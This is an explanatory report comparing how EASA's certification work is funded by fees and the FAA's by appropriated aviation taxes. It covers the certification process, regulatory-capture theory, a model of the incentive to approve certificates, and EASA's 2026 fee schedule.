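# How aviation certification authorities are funded: EASA's fees and the FAA's appropriations

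## What aviation certification authorities do and how they can be paid

An aviation certification authority is a public body that must approve aircraft designs, parts and organisations before they can enter service. The European Union's authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the United States' is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They examine many of the same aircraft but are funded differently. EASA gets most of its income from the fees companies pay it to certify their designs and organisations. The US Congress funds the FAA's certification work through appropriations, which allow the agency to spend a stated sum for a stated period. Most of that money comes from taxes on flying.

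An agency funded by manufacturers' fees might be too lenient with them, and one that depends on the legislature for money might not have enough engineers. Governments considering whether to charge AI developers to fund public AI institutes face the same choice. In aviation, the two arrangements have both been used since 2003.

### From application to type certificate

The most important approval here is the type certificate, which covers a design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The company that asks for a certificate, called the applicant, has the burden of proof. EASA's *From idea to the sky* explains that the applicant develops the aircraft and must demonstrate that it meets the requirements, while the agency's experts check the demonstration.

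EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides the process into four steps and the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) into seven phases, partly because the American process also includes approval of the factory. The technical work follows much the same order in both, beginning with an application and a briefing on the design. EASA checks that the applicant is eligible and sets up a team of experts. The FAA assigns a project manager, works out how many staff the project will need and makes a first assessment of the risks.

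The authority then fixes the certification basis, the set of rules that the design must meet. In Europe this starts with the safety and environmental requirements in force on the day of the application. For a large aeroplane, most of these are in a document called CS-25. New designs often have features that the existing rules do not foresee, so the authority writes extra requirements, called "special conditions", to cover them. For example, CS-25 did not fully cover the additional fuel tank that Airbus wanted to build into the rear fuselage of its long-range A321XLR, so EASA set special conditions on crash safety, fire safety and the protection of the people on board. The FAA can also grant exemptions, or accept an alternative that it finds equally safe. These decisions require judgement beyond following a checklist.

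Once the rules are settled, the applicant proposes how it will prove that it meets each of them, by analysis, simulation, ground test or flight test. The authority has to accept the plan. At this point EASA also decides, based on the risk, how closely its own experts will look at the evidence (its "level of involvement").

The longest step is demonstrating that the design complies. The applicant tests the structure against bird strikes and metal fatigue, flies prototypes and writes up the results. EASA's experts review the documents in Cologne and witness some of the tests. FAA staff check that the prototypes match the design, then authorise and oversee the official flight tests. The applicant has to correct any anomaly found in testing. When the authority is satisfied that the design complies with the whole certification basis, it issues the type certificate.

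US law lets an applicant's own employees or contractors make some of these findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf, a practice called delegation. The FAA dates the practice to the 1920s, regards it as a way to multiply the available expertise, and denies that it amounts to self-certification. Delegation makes budgets harder to compare, because work done by a manufacturer's staff does not appear among the authority's costs.

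The authority's work continues after it issues the certificate. In Europe, the manufacturer must report occurrences that could lead to an unsafe condition and propose a remedy, which EASA then has to validate. This work requires staff for as long as the type is flying, even when no one is applying for anything new. Foreign authorities also have to validate the certificate before the aircraft can enter service in their countries. EASA does this for American designs and the FAA for European ones, under agreements that spare them from repeating the full certification. A manufacturer that sells in both Europe and the United States therefore deals with both authorities and both ways of paying for them.

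### Why it takes years

EASA says certifying a large aircraft usually takes five to seven years. The FAA says certification takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for an amended certificate, which covers a major change to an existing design. The FAA treated the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment of the previous 737. Boeing applied in January 2012, and the FAA finished in March 2017.

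The A321XLR, also a derivative of an earlier aircraft, is an example of how that time is spent. EASA and Airbus held more than 400 meetings of technical experts and between them produced, reviewed and signed off more than 500 certification documents. The programme also took 900 flight-test hours on three aircraft.

Figures for staff time are harder to find. *The Road Less Traveled*, a 2003 article from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes an official of a manufacturers' association who put the FAA's effort on a medium-complexity business jet at 16,000 hours over five years. That is only about two people working full time, but the work needs structural engineers, test pilots, software specialists and others, each for part of the time. An authority has to keep all of them on its payroll and share them among projects. Its costs are therefore mostly salaries, and it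 cannot cut or raise them quickly when the number of applications changes.

### EASA and the FAA

EASA is the younger body, set up by an EU regulation in 2002. Before then, Europe's national authorities cooperated loosely through the Joint Aviation Authorities, as EASA's *20th Anniversary* recounts. According to a European Parliament summary, EASA was to take over certification on 28 September 2003, and member states continued to apply the rules themselves until that date. *EASA after two years operation reaching cruise level*, by Patrick Goudou, its executive director at the time, reports that the agency had 10 staff in 2003 and 150 experts two years later. EASA now has more than 800 employees and serves 31 countries: the EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Besides certifying, it drafts aviation safety rules and inspects how national authorities apply them.

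The FAA is older and does far more. Its *Brief History* traces federal certification of aircraft in the United States to a 1926 law, but the present agency grew out of a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, which killed all 128 people on board. The accident exposed how little anyone had done to keep a growing number of aircraft apart. Congress responded with the Federal Aviation Act of August 1958, and the Federal Aviation Agency began operations on 31 December of that year. It took its present name in 1967, when it became part of the new Department of Transportation.

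That origin is why the FAA runs US air traffic control while EASA runs none, which is the main difference between the two bodies. Of the FAA's roughly 45,000 employees, more than 31,000 work in air traffic services and about 8,000 in aviation safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025). The branch that certifies aircraft has just over 1,300 employees.

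The two agencies' budgets cover different work, so their totals are not directly comparable. EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) gives a total of €259.1 million. The FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* gives $22.6 billion for fiscal year 2026, excluding supplementary infrastructure money. The FAA total includes $9.0 billion for air traffic operations and several billion more for equipment and airport grants. Safety oversight and certification together receive $1.8 billion, or 8 percent, and that figure includes the supervision of airlines and pilots. A closer counterpart to EASA's budget is that of the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, for which the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a trade body, cites $379.2 million in 2026. The match is still rough because EASA's total also pays for its rulemaking and inspections.

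### Four sources of money

A public authority can draw on four sources of money. A fee is a payment by an applicant or certificate holder for work on its own case. A levy is a compulsory payment by all firms in a regulated group, whether or not they have a case before the regulator. Users of a service, such as air passengers, pay an earmarked tax, and the law reserves the proceeds for a related purpose. Taxpayers as a whole pay general taxes, and the legislature divides the proceeds among all government activities.

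To illustrate the difference, suppose that a small company, Corvane, has designed a nineteen-seat aeroplane, and that certifying it takes the authority 40,000 hours over five years at a full cost of €150 an hour, or €6 million in total. Suppose also that Corvane accounts for 0.5 percent of its industry's sales and the largest manufacturer for 40 percent, and that any levy would be proportional to sales. In this example, airlines sell 300 million tickets a year and the country has 60 million taxpayers.

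| Source | Who hands over the €6 million | Corvane's own share |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Corvane alone | €6 million |
| Levy | All manufacturers, including €2.4 million from the largest | €30,000 |
| Earmarked tax | Air passengers, at 0.4 cents a ticket | Nothing |
| General taxation | All taxpayers, at 10 cents each over the five years | Nothing beyond its ordinary taxes |

Under the levy, Corvane's biggest competitor pays 80 times as much towards the new aeroplane's certificate as Corvane does. Under the earmarked tax, most of the payers are people flying in aircraft that the authority certified long ago. The table shows who hands over the money, but others may bear the cost. Corvane would try to recover its fee in the price of the aeroplane, and passengers would eventually pay some of it. For a regulator's independence, though, who pays it directly matters more than who ultimately bears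 the cost.

Official vocabulary often blurs these distinctions. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls both fees and levies "regulatory user fees". GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015) notes that agencies charge some of these for specific services and collect many others from an entire industry at regular intervals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does both, billing companies for the services it provides to them and charging its licensees an annual sum to recover part of its budget. An earlier guide, GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2008), also counts taxes with a "user pays" element as user fees, such as those on airline tickets and aviation fuel. In principle a fee is paid for something the payer chose to request, while a tax is compulsory, but GAO concedes that some fees are hardly voluntary. Anyone who wants to run a radio station needs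 a licence from the only body that issues them, and an aircraft manufacturer is in a similar position.

An agency may also need permission to spend the money it raises. Some US agencies can keep and use the fees they collect, while others can do so only if Congress appropriates them. Aviation tax revenue goes into a dedicated fund, but according to the FAA's *Airport & Airway Trust Fund (AATF)*, the agency can spend it only as Congress appropriates, and could not spend it at all if its legal authorisation lapsed.

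In practice, authorities combine several sources of funding. About two-thirds of EASA's 2026 budget comes from fees and charges and about a sixth from the EU budget. EASA's *2024 Final Annual Accounts* separate the costs of industry-funded work from those of EU-funded work, and the EU money is meant to cover the agency's regulatory activities. The FAA relies mainly on aviation taxes, with a smaller amount from general taxation, but it also charges a few fees. It expected to collect about $11.6 million in 2026 under a heading for foreign repair stations and certification. GAO's 2008 guide says that where a programme benefits both the general public and identifiable users, both should contribute, although it acknowledges that the division of benefits is rarely clear. Certification benefits both, since the manufacturer gains a product it can sell and the public gains safer aircraft.

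### Three suspected failures

The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Funding*, an online reference for regulators, states that a regulator should have enough funding and that the way it is funded should not risk distorting its decisions. Three suspicions about certification authorities follow from these requirements.

A regulator is dependent on industry when it relies on the firms it regulates for money, staff or expertise to a degree that could distort its decisions. GAO's *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) asks whether an agency ever appears to favour a business over the public because of the fees that business pays. This question is about appearances, and GAO does not show that payment has changed any decision. The degree of dependence also varies with the size of the fees. Corvane's €6 million, spread over five years, would be a minor item in a budget like EASA's, while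 the fees of a very large manufacturer might not be. An authority can also be dependent without receiving any money from industry. The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for many of its findings, and in September 2022 it issued a policy to protect those employees from interference by their employers.

The authority also faces pressure to hurry. Until Corvane has its certificate, it has to pay its engineers every month and cannot deliver any aeroplanes, so it will want a decision soon however the authority is funded. The funding might affect how easily the authority can resist that pressure.

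The third suspicion is underfunding, where the authority has too little money for the work the law gives it. The usual sign is a backlog of work that no one is available to do. In its 2027 budget request, the FAA asked for $9.1 million and 46 more positions, mostly to handle certificates and permits for drones and other new kinds of aircraft, and said it hoped to reduce service delays caused by its current staffing levels.

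Backlog and pressure to hurry are easy to confuse because people complain of "delay" in both cases. Suppose that Corvane's certificate arrives eighteen months late. For ten of those months, its test reports lay unread because the authority's only specialist in lightning protection was busy with another project. The specialist then read them, found the analysis unconvincing and asked for a further test, which added the other eight months. A second specialist would have eliminated the ten-month wait without making the scrutiny less thorough, but the authority could have avoided the other eight months only by accepting weaker evidence. A backlog can also increase the pressure to hurry, since an applicant that has already waited ten months will be less patient with a request for another test.

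Published certification times do not show why an authority took as long as it did, and they include the months in which the applicant is redesigning its own product. The FAA spent five years on the 737 MAX, slightly more than its normal range for an amended certificate, but nobody could tell from that number alone whether its engineers were overstretched, under pressure or simply thorough.

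## What theory predicts about fees, taxes and appropriations

Certification can be slow or lenient for reasons unrelated to funding. To tell whether funding plays a part, it helps to know in advance how theory predicts an authority that depends on fees will differ from one that depends on appropriations. Economists and auditors developed most of the arguments for other industries, such as banking, medicines and energy, but the arguments also apply to aircraft.

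### The case for fees

GAO's 2008 guide judges fees by four criteria: efficiency, equity, revenue adequacy and administrative burden. The efficiency argument is that fees discourage overuse. If Corvane paid nothing for 40,000 hours of the authority's time, it would have little reason to use them sparingly. It might apply with a half-finished design and let the authority's engineers find the mistakes. A bill of €150 an hour discourages that. But the fee has to be set at the right level. GAO gives the example of new drug applications, where too high a fee could discourage companies from developing drugs, while too low a fee leads them to overuse the agency's staff.

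Equity has two meanings, which conflict here. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, Corvane should cover the cost of its own certificate. Under the ability-to-pay principle, a company that has not yet sold an aeroplane should pay less than an established manufacturer. GAO lists new industries with high initial costs among the cases where fees may not be the fairest or most efficient choice. An authority can discount newcomers' fees, but someone else must then cover the difference.

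Revenue adequacy means that collections cover the intended share of costs over time. This criterion provides the most testable claim in favour of fees. If applications rise by half, an authority that charges for its hours can bill for 50% more hours and hire people to work them. With a fixed appropriation, it would have the extra work but no extra money. Under fees, staff numbers should therefore follow applications, and test reports should not wait much longer to be read when the industry is busy. Staff numbers will follow applications only loosely, because specialists take time to recruit and train.

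It also fails if the authority cannot spend what it collects. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) charges manufacturers for certifying that their engines meet emission standards. The money goes into a special fund, but officials told GAO that Congress had never appropriated any of it for the certification programme. By the end of fiscal year 2014 the fund held $370 million, and EPA was still running the programme on its ordinary appropriation.

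One drawback of detailed fees is that they are a burden to administer. To bill by the hour, an authority has to record which engineer worked on which project, and applicants will want to check the invoices.

Supporters also argue that fees protect a regulator from yearly politics. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 57 economic regulators. These bodies oversee markets such as energy, water, telecommunications and transport, and most do not certify products. According to the OECD's *Financial resources*, politicians have more scope than usual for undue influence when a regulator's budget is decided, and annual decisions are riskier than multi-year ones because they are more exposed to the politics of the moment. Ninety percent of the regulators had annual budgets.

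Many of those regulators were funded by fees, however, and 91 percent of all respondents submitted their costs to a legislature or budget authority for approval. Charging fees does not remove politicians from the process. The US Federal Communications Commission may collect fees only in the total amounts that Congress specifies in appropriations acts. The Federal Reserve, unlike the commission, has real protection from the yearly budget because it can charge its regional banks whatever it estimates it needs.

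That protection can also weaken accountability. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* reports concerns that fees may escape regular congressional scrutiny. In a study of how to organise regulators, Carrigan and Poole (2015) find that independence encourages expertise and durable decisions but can make regulators less accountable and make it easier for industry to gain control of them. The loss of accountability is not inevitable, because more independent regulators tend to face more accountability measures, according to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*.

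### Capture theory

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate its regulator and the regulator acts in the industry's interest instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971 in *The theory of economic regulation*, where he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there.

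Stigler argued that an industry with political power would want regulation rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then decided which US airlines could operate and had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such policies because each loses little and has no reason to follow the details. Producers are few and each has much to gain, so they organise to lobby, finance campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office, according to ProMarket's summary of the mechanism (2021).

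None of this requires the industry to pay the regulator. Stigler's theory therefore predicts industry influence at both EASA and the FAA, and moving an authority from fees to appropriations would not end it. The theory also implies that a captured authority need not be lenient, because established manufacturers might tolerate slow and expensive certification if it hurt newcomers more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's similar view that large firms can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. For Corvane, a €6 million fee might determine whether the aeroplane gets built. To detect this kind of capture, an investigator would have to compare how an authority treats newcomers and established firms.

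Stigler's claim is too sweeping for safety regulation, which imposes heavy costs on the firms it covers. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. In testimony to the US Senate, Bagley said that laws such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act made it much harder to argue that industry had acquired federal regulation for its own benefit. Scholars turned to subtler explanations, but these still assumed that industry was better organised than the public.

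Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews several of these later models. In "revolving door" models, officials have past or future careers in the industry. Other models cover coercion and lobbying through information. Information matters especially in aviation because the applicant knows its design better than anyone at the authority does.

Moss and Carpenter, who edited a book of case studies on capture, conclude that it varies in degree and that regulators can prevent some of it. According to Wallach's review of the book, they object that most accusations of capture lack a well-specified causal claim, and they reserve the word for something that happens "consistently or repeatedly". By that standard, one badly judged certificate would not show that an authority was captured, let alone that its fees were the reason.

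Fees also raise the more direct suspicion that the authority will avoid upsetting a company because it needs that company's money. The strength of this motive depends on how the fee is designed.

### Unpaid work and bad years

A manager who has to cover salaries from fees will be tempted to put the best engineers on certification, because companies pay for certificates and nobody applies for a new safety rule. Theory therefore predicts that certification will be well staffed while rulemaking, research and general oversight are understaffed. Strict limits on the use of fees make this imbalance worse. GAO's 2013 report on fee design found that such limits strengthen congressional control but make it harder for an agency to move money as needs change.

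The experience of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that work not funded by fees can suffer even when an agency also receives tax money. Drug companies feared that their fees would replace appropriations, so the law allowed the FDA to collect drug fees only if Congress also provided a minimum sum for drug reviews. FDA officials told GAO that protecting this minimum left less money for other activities, including reviewing generic medicines and inspecting factories. The companies' fear had some basis, as a 1997 GAO study of 27 agencies found that fees sometimes appeared to have replaced appropriations.

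A levy avoids part of the problem because it is not tied to an application. All manufacturers and importers of the regulated products pay the FDA's tobacco charge, which funds public education about the dangers of tobacco as well as regulation.

Fee income also falls when the industry does badly. Manufacturers postpone new designs in a recession, but the authority must still oversee the aircraft already flying. Suppose an authority has €100 million in both fee income and costs. If fees fall by 30 percent and it can cut only 10 percent of its costs that year, it is €20 million short. It may dismiss specialists it will need later, or be tempted to approve work faster to attract new applications.

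Annual charges and reserves reduce this risk. FDA officials told GAO that yearly fees on existing drugs and factories were more predictable than fees for new applications. The US Patent and Trademark Office began keeping a reserve in 2010 to protect its operations from downturns. According to the OECD, Latvia's utilities regulator may also carry a surplus forward, but it must return anything above 25 percent of its fee revenue by reducing companies' payments.

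### The case against appropriations

Appropriations remove the authority's need to please fee payers, but give it a reason to please the people who decide its budget. A legislature can give too little or attach conditions. Ministers can interfere later. In the OECD survey, 53 percent of regulators could face spending controls after their budgets were approved, and for a third of all regulators those controls did not need the legislature's consent. Regulators funded from national budgets said there was a substantial risk that their money would be diverted to other bodies or emergencies. If a certification authority lost money this way during an aviation boom, its backlog would grow.

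Industry can use the same route. A manufacturer waiting for a certificate can complain to legislators whose districts include its factories, and some of them may sit on the committee that sets the authority's budget. Even without a budget cut, a few hostile questions at a hearing could make a manager wonder whether another test is worth the trouble. If this happens, the authority's decisions should change after legislators intervene, without new technical evidence to explain the change.

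An earmarked tax shares some features with both fees and appropriations. Air passengers pay the tax but don't submit designs for approval, so the authority has no reason to favour them in a certification decision. However, the revenue depends on the amount of flying rather than the number of applications. Earmarking also doesn't ensure that the agency gets the money. According to GAO, the US Harbor Maintenance Fee, a charge on the value of cargo, raised over $506 million more in 2007 than the government spent from it. A tax at a fixed rate can also lose value, as the federal motor fuel tax has at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993.

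Surveys have not shown that any one source is best. Half of the regulators in the OECD survey relied on fees alone, 28 percent on the national budget and 22 percent on both. The Academy for Educational Development's *Comparative Study of Regulatory Fiscal Autonomy Around the World* (2013) also found that fees and charges were usually the main source of funding for energy regulators. In the OECD survey, 41 percent of the regulators with mixed funding said they had lacked sufficient money at some point in the previous five years, a considerably higher share than in the other two groups. The OECD does not claim that mixed funding caused the shortages. The regulators were judging their own needs, and they responded in early 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted many budgets.

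### Four details that decide the incentive

**Whether payment depends on approval.** A fee that is due even after a refusal gives the authority no immediate financial reason to approve. GAO reports that some agencies also keep the staff and procedures for handling payments separate from those for making decisions. The FDA negotiates performance commitments with the drug industry that cover the steps and timing of a review, but not its outcome. These commitments can still create pressure to hurry. Under hourly billing, every extra test brings in money, so the authority might ask for more tests than it needs.

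Congress sets the EPA's pesticide fees, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, sets its own. An authority that can raise its rates can replace the income it loses from one company by charging the others more. That makes it less dependent on any one company, but an authority with a monopoly could also use this power to overcharge. The OECD therefore recommends setting fees to recover only the regulator's costs, with arm's-length oversight of the rate. It found that 43 percent of fee-funded regulators set their own fees and another 45 percent proposed them to another body.

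US banks can choose another regulator, because switching from a national to a state charter also changes a bank's supervisor. Officials at the OCC, which supervises national banks, told GAO that a reserve helps the OCC stay independent by protecting its income if a bank leaves. An aircraft manufacturer has much less freedom to choose, because it needs approval from the authority in each market where it wants to sell.

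The effect of losing a payer depends on how concentrated an authority's fee income is. An authority with fifty equal payers loses 2 percent of its fee income if one leaves. If the largest payer provides 40 percent, losing it would force the authority to cut staff.

These details interact, and a simple calculation shows how. Imagine an authority with €100 million a year in fees that is considering whether to refuse a certificate. Its expected loss of income is

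(1 − r) × (A + p × F × T)

where A is the payment due only on approval, F is the applicant's yearly fees, and p is the increase in the chance that the applicant will leave for another regulator. T is the number of years before the authority can adjust its costs, and r is the share of the loss that it can recover by charging others more. In the example, half of a year's fees may depend on approval. Where the applicant can leave, a refusal makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and the authority needs three years to adjust.

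| Design of the fee | Applicant's yearly fees | Expected loss from refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Due whatever the decision; no other regulator | €2 million | €0 |
| Same rules, but a dominant payer | €40 million | €0 |
| Half due only on approval; no other regulator | €2 million | €1 million |
| Same rules, but a dominant payer | €40 million | €20 million |
| Half due only on approval; dominant payer can leave | €40 million | €32 million |
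| Same, but the authority can recover three-quarters from others | €40 million | €8 million |

The authority collects €100 million in every case, but a refusal can cost it anywhere from nothing to almost a third of that. In this model, a dominant payer gives the authority an incentive to approve only if the payment depends on approval or the payer can go elsewhere. The payer may also have influence of other kinds, including political.

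The same arithmetic applies to appropriations. Suppose the €100 million comes from the legislature, and refusing a large manufacturer raises the chance of a €20 million budget cut by 5 percentage points. The expected loss is €1 million, even though the manufacturer pays no fee.

The model leaves out the consequences of approving an unsafe aircraft, which could include losing the trust of foreign authorities. It also treats the authority as a single decision-maker. An engineer checking a wing analysis earns the same salary whatever the result, so a financial loss to the authority can affect the finding only if managers pass the pressure on.

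### Predictions for EASA and the FAA

Some observations would fit more than one theory. If EASA treated the largest manufacturers more leniently than small ones, the cause might be their fees, their political influence or their superior knowledge. If the FAA favoured large manufacturers just as much without depending on their fees, the fees would be a poor explanation. This comparison is imperfect because the two authorities also differ in other ways, including how much work they delegate. EASA's charging rules matter too, because they determine whether it would lose money by refusing a certificate.

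| Theory | EASA, funded mainly by fees | FAA, funded mainly by appropriated aviation taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fees let capacity follow demand | Staff numbers rise with applications, and waits stay short | Applications outgrow staff, and a backlog builds up |
| Fees protect against yearly politics | Certification continues through EU budget disputes | Work slows when Congress cuts or delays the money |
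| Fee-funded regulators fear losing payers | Large payers get easier decisions than small ones with similar evidence | Fees make no difference to decisions |
| Industry captures regulators through politics and expertise | Established manufacturers have influence whatever they pay | The same, with Congress as an additional route |
| Fee-funded regulators neglect unpaid work | Rulemaking and general oversight go short before certification does | Shortages do not depend on whether an applicant pays |
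| Fee income falls with the industry | A slump in new projects leaves too little money for staff | Staffing changes only when Congress changes the appropriation |

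## How EASA charges applicants: the rules and the accounts

The European Commission sets EASA's fees under principles laid down in an EU law, and EASA invoices applicants. These rules determine whether EASA loses money when it refuses a certificate.

### Who sets the rates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), which defines EASA's tasks, also sets the principles for its fees. Article 120 lists the agency's sources of income, including fees from applicants and certificate holders. Article 126 requires revenue from these fees to cover "the full cost of the activities related to the services delivered" without building up a significant surplus. If large surpluses or deficits recur, the Commission must revise the fees.

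Full cost includes the employer's pension contributions for staff on fee-funded work, which came to €13.2 million in 2024, about a tenth of fee income. Full cost does not include the risk that EASA will have to pay damages over a certificate, so applicants pay nothing towards that risk. Any damages would come from the EU budget, and EASA's accounts record that the Commission told the agency in 2007 not to take out insurance.

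The cost rule applies to certification as a whole. Article 126 requires each charge for training, publications and other services to reflect the actual cost of the individual service, but it sets no such condition for certificates. The Commission can therefore charge one applicant more than its certificate costs and another less, as long as total fees satisfy the cost rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets EASA's current fees and charges. It replaced a 2019 regulation and has applied since 1 January 2026. The Commission first consulted EASA's Management Board, which includes representatives of the member states and the Commission, and received a favourable opinion in September 2025. Industry gave its views through the Stakeholder Advisory Body, whose members include organisations of manufacturers, airlines and maintenance companies.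 *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, by the regional airline association ERA, traces the changes to a study group that the board had set up to examine the agency's finances. EASA was running deficits at the time, and the group recommended fees that cover all costs. It also recommended seeking a share of the charges that airlines pay for using airspace, to support regulatory work on air traffic management.

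Under the regulation's preamble, fees should also take account of what companies can afford, especially small firms, and should not jeopardise the competitiveness of EU industry. The preamble includes no formula for either limit, and preambles guide the interpretation of a law without creating obligations. Full cost recovery, however, is binding, so when the Commission gives small firms a discount, it has to recover the money from other payers.

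Companies outside the EU can object too, because some of them pay fees. Agko, writing for the European Business Aviation Association, opposed a proposal to charge foreign operators for permission to fly to Europe. One reason was that the United States waives such fees on a reciprocal basis, so European operators might face new American charges. Another was that most business aviation companies are small. The Commission adopted the fees but scaled them by fleet size and aircraft type. An operator with up to five small aircraft pays €1,500 a year for monitoring, and one with more than 40 large aircraft pays €12,000.

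### Flat fees and hourly fees

EASA charges flat fees for most tasks. The fee for a type certificate depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off weight and covers 12 months of work. After approval, the holder pays a lower annual fee for as long as it keeps the certificate. The last column of the table converts the application fee into hours at the 2026 rate of €347 an hour.

| Maximum take-off weight | Application, per year | After approval, per year (EU design) | Hours the application fee would buy |
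|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Over 150,000 kg | €2,885,540 | €1,621,840 | 8,316 |
| 55,000 to 150,000 kg | €2,377,030 | €1,369,570 | 6,850 |
| 22,000 to 55,000 kg | €932,200 | €412,690 | 2,686 |
| 5,700 to 22,000 kg | €590,660 | €67,460 | 1,702 |
| 2,730 to 5,700 kg | €196,530 | €7,470 | 566 |
| 1,200 to 2,730 kg | €22,310 | €3,450 | 64 |
| Up to 1,200 kg | €7,440 | €320 | 21 |

The holder of a certificate for a very light aircraft pays less per year than EASA charges for one hour of its time. Even a simple aeroplane is very unlikely to take only 21 hours a year to certify, so other payers almost certainly cover part of the cost.

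Corvane's nineteen-seat aeroplane would probably fall in the 5,700 to 22,000 kg class. Over five years the company would pay EASA about €2.95 million, enough to buy 8,500 hours at the official rate. If the project took the 40,000 hours assumed earlier, the work would cost €13.9 million at that rate, and Corvane would pay about a fifth of it. A flat fee of this kind is partly a levy, because what each company pays depends more on its place on a scale than on the work its case requires.

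EASA charges less for a change to an existing design than for a new type. For example, a manufacturer might add a new model to a type in the 55,000 to 150,000 kg class, as Airbus did with the A321XLR. If EASA puts the change in its most complex category, the manufacturer pays €672,590 a year at 2026 rates, plus €84,070 for the extra model. The total is about a third of the fee for a new type.

Companies with foreign designs pay less after approval, because the authority in the home country does much of the continuing work. The annual fee for a non-EU aircraft over 150,000 kg is €505,820, less than a third of the fee for a European one. Agreements between the EU and other countries can set separate fees for validating foreign certificates.

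EASA instead bills by the hour for some newer technologies, including air taxis that take off vertically, electric engines and drones that need full certification. The applicant can ask for an estimate, but EASA has to amend it if the work is easier or harder than expected. A start-up whose air taxi took EASA 40,000 hours would owe the whole €13.9 million, while Corvane, with a conventional aeroplane that took just as long, would pay €2.95 million. One advantage for the start-up is that it pays nothing for weeks when nobody at EASA works on its file.

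A manufacturer also needs approval for its design office and its factory. EASA charges for the initial approval and then collects a yearly surveillance fee, which rises with the number of staff. A design organisation with fewer than ten people pays between €3,120 and €11,050 a year for surveillance, depending on what it designs, while one with more than 7,000 people pays €3,996,860.

All the rates rise with EU consumer prices each January. The 2019 regulation had the same mechanism, and EASA's *Information leaflet on the evolution of fees and charges* (2024) lists increases of 7.7 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2024. The application fee for the largest aircraft rose from €2,055,230 in 2020 to €2,532,043 in 2025. The new regulation then raised it by 14 percent, in place of the January inflation adjustment. Most other type certificate fees also rose by 14 percent, but the fee for aircraft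 between 22,000 and 55,000 kg, which include many regional jets, rose by 34 percent.

Because fees are indexed automatically, EASA does not have to argue each year over whether its income should keep up with prices. Indexation does not adjust for changes in the amount of work behind each certificate. The Commission has to adopt new rates to do that, and it has replaced the fee regulation only three times since 2014, including that year's replacement. EASA must review the latest rates two years after they took effect and can propose changes. It must also give the Commission, the board and the industry's advisory body a yearly breakdown of the costs behind the fees.

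### Payment, refusal and delay

Applicants normally pay in advance. EASA can make exceptions after weighing the financial risk, and it can demand a bank guarantee from a company whose finances look weak. Invoices are due within 30 days. If a certificate holder does not pay, EASA may suspend or revoke the certificate, and it keeps sending the annual invoices during a suspension. EASA therefore has little trouble collecting its money, and in 2024 it wrote off only about €4,000 of customer debts.

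For a new aircraft of more than 150,000 kg, the first invoice is €2,885,540. After 12 months, the applicant owes 1/365 of that sum for each further day, or about €7,906. If certification takes five years, the total is

€2,885,540 + (4 × 365 × €7,905.59) = €14.4 million

at constant rates. With 2 percent inflation a year it would be about €15.0 million, and a seven-year project would cost €20.2 million without indexation.

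If EASA rejects an application or stops work on it, the applicant still owes the full fee for earlier billing years and a daily amount for the current one. For example, if EASA decides on the large aircraft after two and a half years, the manufacturer owes €7.2 million whether or not EASA approves the design. So in the model of refusal described earlier, A, the payment due only on approval, is zero for the application fee of a long project.

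There are exceptions for quick decisions. An applicant approved after six months owes the whole first-year fee, while one rejected after six months owes only about half. Minor changes have a single fee, and a rejected applicant owes 50 percent of it. EASA therefore earns slightly more by approving such cases. The fee for a minor change to a large aircraft is €2,650, so EASA receives €1,325 less if it rejects the application.

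The annual fee also starts only with approval. EASA gives up €1.6 million a year, just under 1 percent of the fees it expects in 2026, if it refuses a design over 150,000 kg, but it also avoids the work that the annual fee pays for. That leaves little financial reason to approve a doubtful design.

EASA earns €2.9 million a year from an application while it is pending, compared with €1.6 million after approval and nothing after a refusal. Under the 2026 rates, Corvane would pay EASA about €492,000 for the ten months in which its test reports lay unread, whereas an authority that charged only for hours worked would have earned nothing for that time.

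EASA does not profit from every delay. The daily fee for the largest aircraft covers about 23 hours of staff time, so EASA loses money on each extra day when its specialists work more hours than that. A persistent surplus should also lead the Commission to cut the rates, and the engineers gain nothing from a longer project. Still, the fee gives managers no direct financial reason to clear a queue, which weakens the argument that fees discipline the authority as well as the applicant.

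An applicant that needs time to redesign a part, for instance, can limit its bill by asking EASA to interrupt the work. EASA does not refund the fee if the interruption begins in the first billing year. In later years, the daily charge stops and a new fee begins when work resumes. Otherwise, according to EASA's *Fees & Charges — FAQ*, invoices continue every 12 months until approval.

Before work begins, the rules favour the applicant. Article 10(4) of the fee regulation lets EASA delay starting work on a new application when an exceptional, temporary surge of work coincides with a reduction in its capacity. It must tell the applicant why and, where possible, when it expects to start. Billing begins only when the work does, so EASA gets no income from an application while it is deferred. In deciding which applications to defer, EASA must consider its resources, the expected workload, the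 effect on other projects and the application's relevance to safety, but the list does not include how much the applicant pays.

### The 2026 budget

Fees make up two-thirds of EASA's 2026 budget. The budget also includes a large sum that EASA already had, so industry's share of the agency's new income is higher than two-thirds.

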